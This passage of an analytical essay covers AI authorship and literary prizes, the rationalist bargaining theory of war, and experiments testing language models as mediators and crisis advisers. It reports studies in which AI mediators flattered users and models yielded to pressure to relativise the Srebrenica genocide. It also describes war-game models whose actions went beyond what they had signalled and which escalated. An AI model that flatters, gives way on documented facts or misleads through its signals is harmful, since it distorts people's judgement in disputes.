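The result with Queneau looks like prejudice. Whether a passage sounds Cockney doesn't depend on who wrote it, so anyone whose answer changes with the label has made a mistake. But a reader who enjoys a story less after learning that nobody meant it has not necessarily made a mistake, just as readers of *Fragments* were not wrong to feel differently about it.

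Raj and colleagues found that readers penalised a story by a person using AI as much as a story by AI alone. This is hard to explain as a judgement of achievement, because readers who were giving credit for what a person had done should have penalised the first story less. Perhaps they assumed that the person had done almost nothing, but the result looks more like a general dislike of AI. Raj and colleagues attribute the penalty to a loss of perceived authenticity, and ratings of authenticity did account for it statistically. However, people who dislike a story for any reason may also call it inauthentic, so this doesn't establish the cause.

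The effect is also small, and a play much better than *Hamlet* could easily survive a loss of 6 per cent. But in most of these experiments the supposed human author was an unnamed participant in an earlier study, with no great achievement to admire. The loss might be much larger if people learned that a machine had written *King Lear*, but nobody has measured that.

### What prizes reward

Many prizes now require a human author. Entrants to Luxembourg's 2026 national literary contest must sign the Culture Ministry's *Déclaration sur l'honneur*, swearing that they used no AI, and their work must be "strictly personal". The Collectivité européenne d'Alsace, a regional authority in France, has a similar rule for its contest, which aims to promote amateur writing. A machine's story would defeat that purpose even if it were the best entry. Such rules are compatible with the text view, because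 judges can rank the entries by their words alone and still restrict the contest to people.

Three French technology entrepreneurs took the opposite approach on 21 October 2026, when they launched the Prix Pascal for unpublished fiction in French written with AI. "Only the work itself matters," they said in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *New literary prize launched for books ‘written with AI’* (2026). At the launch they had no jury and had announced no prize money, but they planned to give the award in mid-December.

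The prize's rules don't fit its slogan, because if only the work mattered, the organisers would have no reason to exclude novels written without AI. The News International's *AI-written books can now win a literary prize* (2026) reports that entrants also have to explain which model and prompts they used. That would make sense if the prize also rewards skill in directing a model, the kind of achievement Chiang credited to Miller. Dancey-Downs, in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*, sees the prompts as proof that a machine did the writing, and calls the prize "a dispiriting provocation". She and the organisers disagree about which human contributions deserve a prize, but both want to know what the human did.

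### A better text without a greater achievement

On the text view, a machine's play is better than *Hamlet* if it does more for good readers, even though no human wrote it. On the achievement view, the machine might have written a better text without achieving anything greater. Someone could prefer watching the machine's play and still think, without contradiction, that Shakespeare's achievement was more impressive because he had a grammar-school education and wrote while helping to run a theatre company.

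How much credit the machine deserved would depend on what counts as an achievement. If it means overcoming difficulty, a superintelligence would deserve less credit than a weaker program that wrote the same play, because the play would be easier for it to write. If it means doing something valuable that nobody had done before, an original play could qualify however easily the machine wrote it.

People who predict that AI will write better plays than Shakespeare usually mean better texts, and the achievement view doesn't contradict them. On that view, they would be wrong only if they also meant that the AI would be a greater artist than Shakespeare. If an AI wrote a play on request in a few seconds, much of the credit would go to its engineers, for their engineering.

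## Why wars are fought when a settlement would cost less

Whether greater intelligence could end war depends on what causes wars. A clever mediator could prevent wars that happen because nobody has thought of suitable terms, but cleverness may not be enough when neither side can trust the other to keep to the terms.

The political scientist James Fearon set out the standard theory in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He started from the fact that war is costly, so both sides would be better off if they agreed at the start to whatever division the fighting would eventually produce. An explanation of a war therefore has to include why the two sides didn't find a settlement that both preferred to fighting, as well as why each wanted to win.

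### The bargaining range

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a territory worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60 per cent chance of winning all of it, and the war costs each side the equivalent of 10. Fighting is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B, so any settlement that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than war. These settlements make up the bargaining range. In general, A's share can lie anywhere between

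100p − a and 100p + b,

where p is A's chance of winning and a and b are the costs of war to A and B. The width of the range is a + b, the total cost of the war, so more destructive wars leave more room for agreement.

Fearon needed three assumptions for this result. The first is that A has some true probability of winning, even if nobody knows it. The second is that neither side likes gambling with its territory, though he thought Hitler might have been an exception. The third is that the two sides can divide the territory in any proportion.

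The theory fits the fact that most rivals don't fight. The 80,000 Hours podcast, which interviewed the economist Christopher Blattman, summarises his view that hundreds of hostile groups know what war would cost and prefer to "loathe one another in peace".

In Fearon's model, states can go to war even when acceptable terms are as easy to find as a number between 50 and 70. Real disputes are more complicated because they involve many issues at once, and an AI might well find combinations of concessions that diplomats have missed.

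### Hidden strength

Suppose B thinks A has only a 30 per cent chance of winning. B then expects fighting to be worth 70 − 10 = 60, so it offers A at most 40. A knows its chance is really 60 per cent, so it refuses anything below 50. No offer satisfies both, although the true bargaining range runs from 50 to 70.

A could correct B's mistake by revealing how strong it is, but a weak A would also claim to be strong to get a better deal, so B has no reason to believe the claim. A may be unable to prove its strength without losing its advantage. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50% chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had better spies and knew how much its army had improved. The Russians would not have believed Japanese boasts, and explaining the Japanese war plan would have made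 it less likely to work.

B may risk war even if it reasons perfectly, because it doesn't know how strong A is. Suppose A's chance of winning is either 60 or 30 per cent, with equal probability, and B can make only one offer. To avoid the losses of war, a strong A would accept 50 and a weak A would accept 20. If B offers 50, it keeps 50 for certain. If it offers 20, a weak A accepts and B keeps 80, but a strong A fights and B can expect only 30. The low offer is worth 55 to B on average, so B makes it, and war follows half the time.

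In that example, whether there is a war depends on whether A happens to be strong. The political scientist Erik Gartzke criticized Fearon's account on this basis in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), arguing that its conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. If so, explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon had already accepted that secrets and reasons to lie can't alone explain why some crises lead to war and others don't, because states always have both.

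A strong state can make its claims believable by doing something a weak one would find too risky, such as mobilising its army. But mobilising can start the war it was meant to prevent. In July 1914, Russia told Germany that it would not tolerate military action against Serbia. The German foreign minister had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect. By the time the powers were sending signals that nobody could dismiss as bluster, backing down was much harder.

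AI could reduce the uncertainty by estimating an army's strength from satellite images, shipping records and intercepted messages. It would have more trouble finding out what settlement a government would privately accept, and the other side could use its own AI to mislead. Language models already mislead opponents in war games. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, which built its credibility, but at higher levels it usually went further than it had signalled. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) concludes that more capable AI may not solve such bargaining failures by default, because they come from the parties' incentives rather than a lack of ability.

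Better information can even hurt the side that has it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which a defender can guess which of two equally likely situations it is in, or decline to guess. A wrong guess is disastrous, so without help the defender declines. The attacker expects this and chooses the move that works best against it, leaving the defender with a payoff of 3. If the attacker knows that an AI is telling the defender the right answer, it expects a correct guess and switches to another move, which lowers the defender's payoff to 2. The defender would do better without the AI, but only if the attacker were sure the defender wasn't using one.

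### A limit on every mediator

A mediator could ask each side in confidence for the least it would accept, then propose a settlement in between. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that even for a simple sale, no such procedure can be relied on to produce every worthwhile deal.

Suppose a painting's value to its owner and its value to a buyer are independent, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and neither person knows the other's value. Each secretly names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. If both named their true values, every worthwhile sale would go through. But if the seller does so, a buyer who values the painting at 80 does best by naming about 53. When each person uses the pricing strategy that is best against the other's, a seller who values the painting at 40 asks for about 52, and a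 buyer who values it at 60 offers about 48. The sale fails, although any price between 40 and 60 would have suited both.

Under these rules, the painting is sold only if it is worth at least 25 more to the buyer than to the seller. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other rules produce a larger average gain. About 44 per cent of the worthwhile sales fail, but these are the least valuable and account for only 16 per cent of the possible gain.

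The textbook chapter *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* explains why. To make honesty the buyer's best policy in every case, a mediator must give the buyer the whole gain from the sale. The same is true of the seller, so the mediator would have to hand out the gain twice. An outsider could pay the difference, which averages about 17 per pair of traders in this example.

The theorem covers every possible procedure, so it limits a superintelligent mediator as much as a human one. But it applies only when each person's value can fall anywhere in a continuous range, the two ranges overlap, both people are free to refuse, and nobody subsidises the deal. If the painting could instead be worth only 10 or 40 to the seller and only 0 or 30 to the buyer, a fixed price of 20 would produce every worthwhile sale. The theorem also assumes that the mediator has to rely on what the two people tell it. An AI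 that could work out both values from other evidence could propose a price between them.

Unlike the buyer and seller of a painting, the two sides in a dispute always know that there is a gain to share, because a settlement avoids the costs of war. Fey and Ramsay adapted the theorem to allow for this in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, and found that uncertainty about each other's costs need not prevent peace. If everyone knows that A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, a mediator can propose a 60–40 split, and neither side would rather fight, whatever its costs. But when the sides are uncertain about each other's strength and the costs of war are low enough, no procedure that leaves both free to refuse can guarantee peace without outside money.

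*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) works out how well the best possible mediator would do. Suppose each side is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong side beats a weak one 80 per cent of the time, equal opponents have even chances, and war destroys a fifth of a territory worth 100. A strong side expects 64 from fighting a weak opponent and 40 from fighting a strong one. The average is 52, so a strong side that knows nothing more about its opponent won't accept an equal split, which gives it 50. But if the mediator gave extra territory to anyone who claimed to be strong, weak sides would claim it too.

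The best mediator discourages weak sides from exaggerating their strength by sometimes giving up when both sides claim to be strong. With these numbers, it has to give up in 57 per cent of those cases, and about one in seven of all disputes ends in war. A mediator known never to give up would do worse, because weak sides could exaggerate without risk. A mediator that could measure each side's strength directly could always find terms that both would accept.

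Hörner and colleagues also found that the mediator does not need the power to enforce its terms. When a strong side faces a weak one, the mediator proposes a 64–36 split in the strong side's favour about 69 per cent of the time and an equal split otherwise. A strong side that is offered an equal split can't tell whether its opponent is weak, so it has no reason to refuse. The mediator must meet each side separately and keep each side's secrets, as Henry Kissinger did in the Middle East in the 1970s. An AI mediator would have to persuade both governments that it was keeping their secrets.

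### Promises that nobody can enforce

Hidden information is a poor explanation of long wars. After a few years of fighting, both sides usually know how strong and determined the other is. Yet Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, cites figures showing that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, and 39 lasted at least ten. He also thinks hidden information is a poor explanation of Britain's decision to go to war with Germany in 1939. Britain became more certain of Hitler's aims after he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, and fought because it was unwilling to satisfy them.

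Powell's alternative is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side can't bind itself to keep it later. Suppose a territory yields an income of 1 a year for ten years, and the winner of a war would keep all of it. B would have a 60 per cent chance of winning now, but only 20 per cent from next year. War would cost each side 0.1 a year. If B attacks now, it can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 a year, or 5.0 over the ten years.

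A can't offer B a peace worth that much. A could give B the whole income of 1.0 this year. But from next year, A could expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 a year by fighting, so it would never leave B more than 0.3. B would therefore get at most 1.0 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 from peace, so it attacks, even though neither side has made a mistake or hidden anything. The terms B would have to accept later are reason enough for it to attack now, even if it doesn't fear an attack from A.

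An enforcer who guaranteed B between 0.5 and 0.7 every year would remove the reason to fight. B would receive between 5.0 and 7.0 over the ten years. A would receive the other 3.0 to 5.0, and it could expect only 3.0 from a war now. The enforcer would have to be strong enough to stop A from breaking the deal next year, when A would have the most to gain by breaking it. (A later section discusses whether a world government could do this.)

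A slower shift in power may allow peace without an enforcer. If B's chance of winning fell only to 40 per cent, A could expect 0.5 a year from fighting later, so it could credibly leave B up to 0.5. Peace could then give B as much as 5.5, which is more than it would expect from war. Powell found that several kinds of war have the same explanation, which is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts so quickly that the side gaining power can't credibly promise the other enough to make up for the shift.

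In 1914 German leaders worried that Russia was growing stronger. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thought the promise wasn't worth making because it so clearly couldn't be enforced. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands from Finland for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to demand more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid.

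An advantage in striking first causes a similar problem. Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 100, and A has a 75 per cent chance of winning a war if it attacks first but only 45 per cent if B does. If war costs each side 10, A needs at least 65 to prefer peace and B needs at least 45. These add up to 110, so any division of the territory leaves at least one side better off attacking. Fearon doubted that this advantage often causes war by itself, but it narrows the range of stable settlements and makes the other causes more dangerous.

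A superintelligence could help by predicting shifts in power early enough for the parties to plan for them. It could divide a large concession into small steps, so that neither side gained a sudden advantage, or design inspections that catch cheating quickly. It might also invent weapons that favour the defender. But understanding a promise perfectly doesn't make it binding, and a more intelligent B in the example would only be more certain that it should attack.

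AI could also cause the problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a state that is about to gain a decisive military advantage from powerful AI. A rival might attack first because it fears how that state would use the advantage. The leading state may intend no harm, but saying so isn't enough, because an aggressive state would say the same. The leading state has to show restraint by giving something up, such as some of its freedom to act.

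### Stakes that cannot be divided

Fearon thought that all-or-nothing stakes were rarely the real cause of a war. Such stakes may leave no compromise that both sides prefer to fighting. For example, two candidates can't both be king of Spain, and a dispute over that throne led to the war between France and Prussia in 1870. But states can compensate each other with money, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska, or with concessions on other issues. They could also take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate building contracts.

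Powell argued that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. In the original example, A and B could hold a lottery for the territory that gave A a 60 per cent chance and B a 40 per cent chance. These are the same odds as in war, without the costs, so the lottery is worth 60 to A rather than 50, and 40 to B rather than 30. But if B loses the draw, it has nothing and could still expect 30 from fighting, so it has a reason to ignore the result.

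An AI could invent compensation that nobody had considered, and it could run a lottery that both sides knew to be fair, but it could not make the loser accept the result. It also could not easily persuade people to treat a holy city as something to buy or draw lots for. Fearon noted that having rival candidates take turns as king would have violated so many conventions that no government could have got its own people to accept it.

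### Leaders who do not pay and people who want revenge

Fearon's model treats each state as a single person. Blattman's list of causes drops that assumption. According to *Chris Blattman on the five reasons wars happen* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022), the list includes uncertainty and commitment problems, and adds leaders who suffer few of a war's losses, "intangible" motives such as revenge, and misperceptions.

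A deal is still possible when a leader bears none of the costs of war. In the first example, A's leader would then insist on at least 60 rather than 50, and B would still concede up to 70. But if the leader also expected a private benefit worth 15 from the war, such as staying in power, he would insist on at least 75, and no deal would be possible. In UChicago News' *New book examines roots of violence, paths to peace*, Blattman cites Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine as an example, because Putin bears few of the war's costs and has nationalist ambitions.

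Democratic leaders may also consider how a war would affect their own families. Blattman told Thought Economics about a study of votes in the US Congress over about 150 years, in which members with sons aged 18 to 24 tended to oppose conscription, while those with daughters or no children were more willing to vote for war. If those members were trying to protect their sons, armies of machines might make war more likely, because nobody's sons would have to fight.

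Revenge can also eliminate the bargaining range. If hurting A is worth 25 to B, then fighting is worth 55 to B instead of 30. A still needs at least 50, so no division of territory worth 100 can satisfy both. According to New York Journal of Books' *Why We Fight*, peasants in El Salvador fought their landlords because they resented how they were treated, rather than in the hope of gaining land. An offer of land would not have addressed that grievance.

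An AI could show the people who suffer in a war more clearly what they stand to lose, or find something that would satisfy an injured side without bloodshed, such as a trial or an apology. But neither the leader nor the avenger is necessarily making a mistake, and an honest adviser might have to tell the leader that he would personally gain from war.

### How much of war is a mistake?

Greater intelligence would help most if wars come from poor reasoning, which Fearon distinguished from hidden information. Two perfectly rational governments with the same evidence should reach the same estimate of who would win. Real governments may disagree because war is complicated and their analysts reason imperfectly, but this is not a rational explanation in Fearon's strict sense. If B underestimates A only for that reason, a better analyst could correct the estimate, and the deal between 50 and 70 would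 be possible again.

Mistakes of this kind may be common. If leaders reasoned as the model assumes, an opponent's refusal to back down would sometimes lead them to lower their estimate of their own chances of winning. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, although leaders often revised their opinion of an opponent's willingness to fight. He concluded that imperfect reasoning might cause more disagreements about military strength than secrets do. This is a serious concession to critics who think the model makes leaders too rational, and it is encouraging for anyone who hopes that AI could prevent wars.

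But a correct forecast prevents a war only if leaders believe it. The historian Geoffrey Blainey, whom Fearon discusses, attributed much of the optimism before wars to national moods that facts could not justify, and to leaders who surround themselves with people who agree with them. A leader who dismisses generals for bringing bad news could also switch to an AI model that gives more favorable forecasts.

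## How well AI mediates disputes

Mediators help people reach an agreement but can't impose one. They often start by talking privately with each side to find out what it cares about most. They then look for trades that would leave both sides better off, draft terms, and try to keep tempers under control. Researchers have tested language models on each of these tasks, nearly always in small disputes between people who had little to lose.

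### Hearing each side in private

Human mediators often skip private conversations because of cost and lack of time. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) cites a survey of over 1,000 mediators in which 34 per cent skipped any substantial talk before the first session in civil cases, and 61 per cent in family cases. An AI could talk to everybody at once. Bergen and Kraus built an AI mediator from several copies of GPT-4o. One copy talked to the user, another estimated the user's preferences, and a third could reject a message before the user saw it.

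Researchers tested an AI mediator on students who were preparing for an imaginary dispute with two roommates about chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty students spent eight to ten minutes with the AI and 18 others with professional mediators. Trust in the mediator and confidence in a good outcome rose by similar amounts in both groups. The AI's estimates of what the students wanted had 36 per cent less error than the professionals'.

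But the AI flattered people, affirming the user in 36.6 per cent of its messages, compared with 18.9 per cent for the professionals. Students who talked to it afterwards rated the disputed issues as slightly more important, by 0.20 points on a five-point scale, while those who talked to a professional rated them 0.36 points less important. A mediator wants people to become more flexible, so the AI may have done some harm. In a second study with 22 students, stricter instructions reduced the share of affirming messages to 16.8 per cent, but the rise in trust was not statistically significant. None of the students went on to negotiate, so nobody knows which preparation would have led to better agreements.

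The students also had no reason to mislead the mediator. Governments often do, because a side that seems easy to satisfy gets worse terms.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator drafts statements for groups that disagree about politics. Its makers at Google DeepMind named it after Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

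1. Each member of a small group, usually five people, privately writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads the paragraphs and drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts, from each member's paragraph, how that member would rank the drafts.
4. A program counts the predicted rankings as votes and selects the most popular drafts.
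5. The members rank these drafts themselves, then privately criticise the one that comes first.
6. The machine uses the criticisms to draft and select new statements. The members rank those too, and finally choose between the original winner and the revised one.

This is best-of-N selection with a separate judge for each reader. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later paper by Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), gives 32 as an example of the number of drafts. It reports that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people endorsed. The counting rule stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which is useful because language models tend to repeat themselves.

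To compare the machine with people, the researchers made one random member of each of 75 groups the mediator, with some training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Groups chose the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The machine's statements were longer (126 words on average, against 105), but people still agreed with them more after the researchers corrected for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, though not clearly fairer as summaries of the group's opinions. The machine took seconds to write a statement, while the human mediators took several minutes. The human mediators were not professionals, so the result shows a modest advantage over amateurs, though the system used a model that is now very old.

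People's opinions also moved closer together. The majority's lead over the minority, which is 60 percentage points when a group splits 80 to 20, grew by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Groups that only read one another's opinions did not converge. However, opinions converged similarly when the human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may have contributed more than the AI did.

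The researchers ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Opinions shifted in a consistent direction on five of nine questions, including prisons and asylum, but not at all on Brexit, which is probably more like the issues behind a war.

An election is also the wrong procedure for a peace treaty. If three members of a group of five rank one draft first, it wins however much the other two hate it. The criticism stage partly corrects this. Minorities made up 29 per cent of the average divided group, and their weight rose from 0.29 in the first statements to 0.36 in the revised ones. But two governments can each refuse to sign, and a vote between two voters who disagree is a tie. A better rule for them would choose the draft that the less satisfied side likes most. An earlier version of the machine included such a rule, which considered only the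 most dissenting participant.

Critics have objected to the machine's aim more than to its results. The 2026 paper *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be structured to produce consensus. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic debate. Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement as a fair record of a disagreement. They concede that talking to a machine in private gives people no chance to get to know one another.

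The objection about consensus matters less for a ceasefire, because agreement is the whole purpose. But the participants only had to agree with a paragraph, which didn't require them to give anything up.

### Finding trades and calming anger

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, September 2026) reports an experiment in which people had something to give up. In it, 164 people each played an online seller in a dispute with a customer played by GPT-4o. The customer had ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew, thought the wrong one had arrived, and wanted a refund. The seller thought the customer had misread the listing, and each had posted a bad review of the other. GPT-5 mediated 55 of the disputes, untrained people recruited online mediated 50, and the other 59 had no mediator.

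Each side divided 100 points among the issues to show what mattered most, and later scored points for what it got. The customer gave 57 points to a refund, 16 to getting the seller's review removed and 14 to keeping its own review online. The average seller gave 39 points to avoiding a refund, 30 to getting the customer's review removed and 16 to keeping its own. If they compromise on a partial refund and leave both reviews up, the customer scores 42.5 and the seller about 35. If they instead trade a full refund for the deletion of the customer's review, and the seller's review stays up, both do better, with the customer scoring 57 and the seller 46.

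The AI suggested trades at 38 per cent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators, who tended to be vague. One merely told the two sides that they would both have to compromise.

The evidence that these suggestions helped is weaker. In disputes with more room for trades, the two sides' combined score tended to be higher with the AI than with a human mediator. But this result was only marginally significant (p = 0.056), meaning that chance alone would produce a pattern at least as strong about one time in 18. The AI also did not clearly produce more deals. The two sides failed to agree in 47 per cent of disputes with the AI, 54 per cent with no mediator and 58 per cent with a human one, but the groups were small enough that chance could easily explain these differences.

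The AI seemed to calm people down. On a scale from 0 to 1, negative emotion in the seller's messages fell from 0.24 before the AI spoke to 0.18 afterwards, while it did not fall significantly after a human mediator spoke. However, another model scored this emotion by combining anger, fear and sadness. Its scores correlated moderately with human ratings for anger (0.58), but barely for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03). For anger alone, the difference between the three conditions was not quite significant.

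Both kinds of mediator could see how the two sides had divided their points. This made it easier to measure skill at finding trades, but it removed the central problem in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, that people have reasons to hide what they would accept.

People may also become calmer but still want the same things. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which an AI assistant suggested messages to one person in a divisive political conversation. The other person reported a better conversation, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but neither changed position on the policy.

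A mediator also has to know when to speak. *CC-MEDIATION* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on conversations in which a cultural disagreement breaks out, asking at which of several turns a mediator should step in. The models were right between 11 and 36 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent for guessing. All six were small or old. Further training on similar conversations raised the accuracy of three of them above 91 per cent, so the weakness looks fixable. But a model wrote all the conversations, and the right moment may be harder to identify in real arguments.

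### When models make conflicts worse

A mediator who wants everyone to agree may treat every dispute as one between two reasonable views. Kryshtal (2026), in *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?*, tested nine versions of models from four companies for this and related faults, such as failing to recognise ethnic slurs, using 90 conversations about real conflicts for each version. The best version failed in 6 per cent of conversations and the worst in 47 per cent. When users pressed for "balance" about atrocities for which international courts had assigned responsibility, five of the nine failed 80 to 100 per cent of the time. For example, when a user asked Grok 4 to stop describing the Srebrenica massacre as genocide in the title and opening of a summary, it did so and presented the legal finding as one interpretation among several.

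Claude Sonnet 4 scored the answers and was also one of the models tested. Only a version of it did as well under pressure as without pressure, which might reflect some bias towards its own answers. But an OpenAI model had the lowest overall failure rate, so this bias can't explain all the results.

Kryshtal tested how models talk about conflicts, not how they mediate them. Human mediators often avoid assigning blame to keep both sides talking, so some of these failures might be acceptable in a negotiation, but helping one side deny a documented massacre would not be. The Habermas Machine has a related weakness. It doesn't check facts, so a group who all believed the same falsehood could get a well-written statement of it.

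Simulated crises have produced more alarming results. For *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In 95 per cent of the games, both sides used nuclear alerts, threats or demonstrations. The models chose actions from a list that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and they never chose any of the eight concessions on it, even when losing.

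The design of the game explains some of this. Every game ended with a winner, and most ended in a knockout, so a model had a reason to fight on. The concessions were ways of giving in rather than deals in which both sides give something up. Random accidents sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. These accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars, although GPT-5.2 had already chosen extreme steps on those turns. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

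Deadlines seem to have mattered most. On a scale where 450 means using tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 means all-out war, GPT-5.2's typical peak was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. It lost every game without a deadline and won three-quarters of the games with one. But only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. The refusal to make concessions occurred in every scenario, so it is harder to attribute to any one of them.

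*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the best check on how much the scenario matters. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models answered every version of each question five times, with the options in random order. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8 and 23 per cent of the time, far less often than Payne's results might suggest. However, these were single decisions, while in Payne's games tension could build over many turns.

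The answers were also inconsistent. On about a third of the escalation questions, a model's most frequent answer appeared at most three times out of five. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three of the models more aggressive.

It therefore seems wrong to conclude from one simulation that language models are warlike. But their inconsistency is itself dangerous, because a government that consults a model only once in a crisis could get advice that the model would not repeat a minute later.

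### What diplomats do with it

In the clearest recent example of AI in peace talks, the AI advises one side. On 27 November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, Vladimir Putin's special envoy, told a conference in Moscow that he uses AI to prepare for negotiations with Ukraine. According to РБК-Україна's *У Путіна зізналися, що користуються ШІ для підготовки до переговорів з Україною*, he said one could ask AI how to make the deal reflect Russia's position more and how to argue better for Russia's concerns. He didn't name the models he uses. 24 Канал's *Переговорщик Путина Дмитриев заявил, что консультируется с ИИ по поводу мирного соглашения* (2026) reports that he uses AI to analyse drafts of the peace agreement. This is his own account, and it doesn't show that the AI improved the drafts or brought an agreement closer.

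International organisations seem more cautious. OKFN's *A Peace Negotiator’s Guide to AI* (2026) advertises a course on AI in conflict resolution for staff at organisations such as the United Nations and the African Union. Miloš Strugar, a senior UN mediation adviser whose centre runs the course, says the work needs "superior human intelligence".

If every side had an adviser like Dmitriev's, the effect on peace would depend on what the advisers told them. In the earlier dispute over a territory worth 100, war costs each side 10 and the bargaining range runs from 50 to 70. Suppose A's adviser puts A's chance of winning at 70 per cent, while B's adviser puts A's chance at 50 per cent. A now insists on at least 60 and B offers at most 60, so the range shrinks to a single point. If the advisers were any more optimistic, it would disappear. In general, the width of the range is the total cost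 of war minus the gap that optimism creates between the two sides' estimates. Advisers that flatter their users, as the first version of Bergen and Kraus's did, could therefore make war more likely.

Accurate advisers could make the two estimates converge again, but neither government is likely to trust a model that the other side controls. Even a shared model might not give them the same advice, since Jensen and colleagues found that the answers depend on which country is asking.

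The advisers could also negotiate with each other. *Habermolt*, a 2026 paper, proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because people have limited time to read and write. AI representatives for two governments could compare thousands of possible agreements in an afternoon and might find trades that tired diplomats would miss. Each would still have to decide how much to reveal about what its government would accept.

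### From a basketball jersey to a war

A seller who walked away from the jersey dispute lost the chance of a bonus of up to $3. Nobody in these experiments risked their life, answered to an army, or had lost a relative because of the other side. The experiments also left out most of what makes wars hard to settle.

| Cause of war | Closest test | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden strength or aims | Hale and Gratch | The mediator could see both sides' preferences |
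| Promises nobody can enforce | None | A deal counted as soon as both sides accepted it |
| Stakes that are hard to divide | None | The sides could trade refunds, reviews and apologies |
| Leaders who gain from war | None | People negotiated only for themselves |
| Revenge | Hale and Gratch | The worst injury was a bad review |
| Overconfidence | *AI Arms and Influence* | Models misjudged one another, with no mediator to correct them |

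Two of these gaps would be easy to fill. Researchers could hide each side's points from the mediator and let people profit from exaggerating. They could also let either side break the deal in a later round, after its position had improved, and see whether an AI designs agreements that survive. Revenge and leaders who gain from war would be much harder to study. In those cases, better terms may not be enough, and a mediator might have to change what people want.

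## Could greed and the will to fight be removed?

Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that people fight for gain, for safety and for reputation. Greed explains only the fighting for gain, so after removing greed, many people would still fight because they were afraid or felt insulted. A superintelligence might try to end lasting conflicts by making everyone rich, forcing everyone to keep agreements, or changing what people want.

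### Making everyone rich

If AI made energy, food and housing nearly free, much of what people fight over would lose its value. Suppose two states each value a territory at 100, of which 80 comes from oil and farmland and 20 from a shrine. If the oil and farmland lost nine-tenths of their value, the territory would be worth 28. Rich countries would also have more to lose from a war. In the earlier example of a territory worth 100, if each side's losses from war rose from 10 to 30, the bargaining range would widen from 50–70 to 30–90.

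The shrine would still be worth 20, which is now most of the value in dispute, and no factory can make another. Offering money for it could make things worse. In 2007 the psychologist Jeremy Ginges, the anthropologist Scott Atran and two colleagues showed imaginary peace deals to Jewish settlers and to Palestinians. Some of them regarded what they would have to give up as sacred, and adding a large payment to the deal made this group angrier and more supportive of violence. They became less so when the other side also gave up something it held sacred. An AI with unlimited money might therefore achieve less than one with a good idea of what each side could give up.

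Some other goods are scarce because their value depends on what other people have. The economist Fred Hirsch called them positional goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Examples are the house with the best view in town and a degree from the most selective university. Rank is the purest case. If a judge ranks ten people from first to tenth, nobody can move up unless somebody else moves down, however rich they all become.

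Many people say they would give up comfort for rank. The economist Robert Frank asks readers whether they would rather have a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000, or a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000. He reports that most choose the smaller house. In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway put a similar question to people at Harvard's school of public health. About half would rather earn $50,000 where others earned $25,000 than earn $100,000 where others earned $200,000. Far fewer made the same trade for holidays, so people don't treat everything as a contest. The choices were also hypothetical, so no one had to give anything up.

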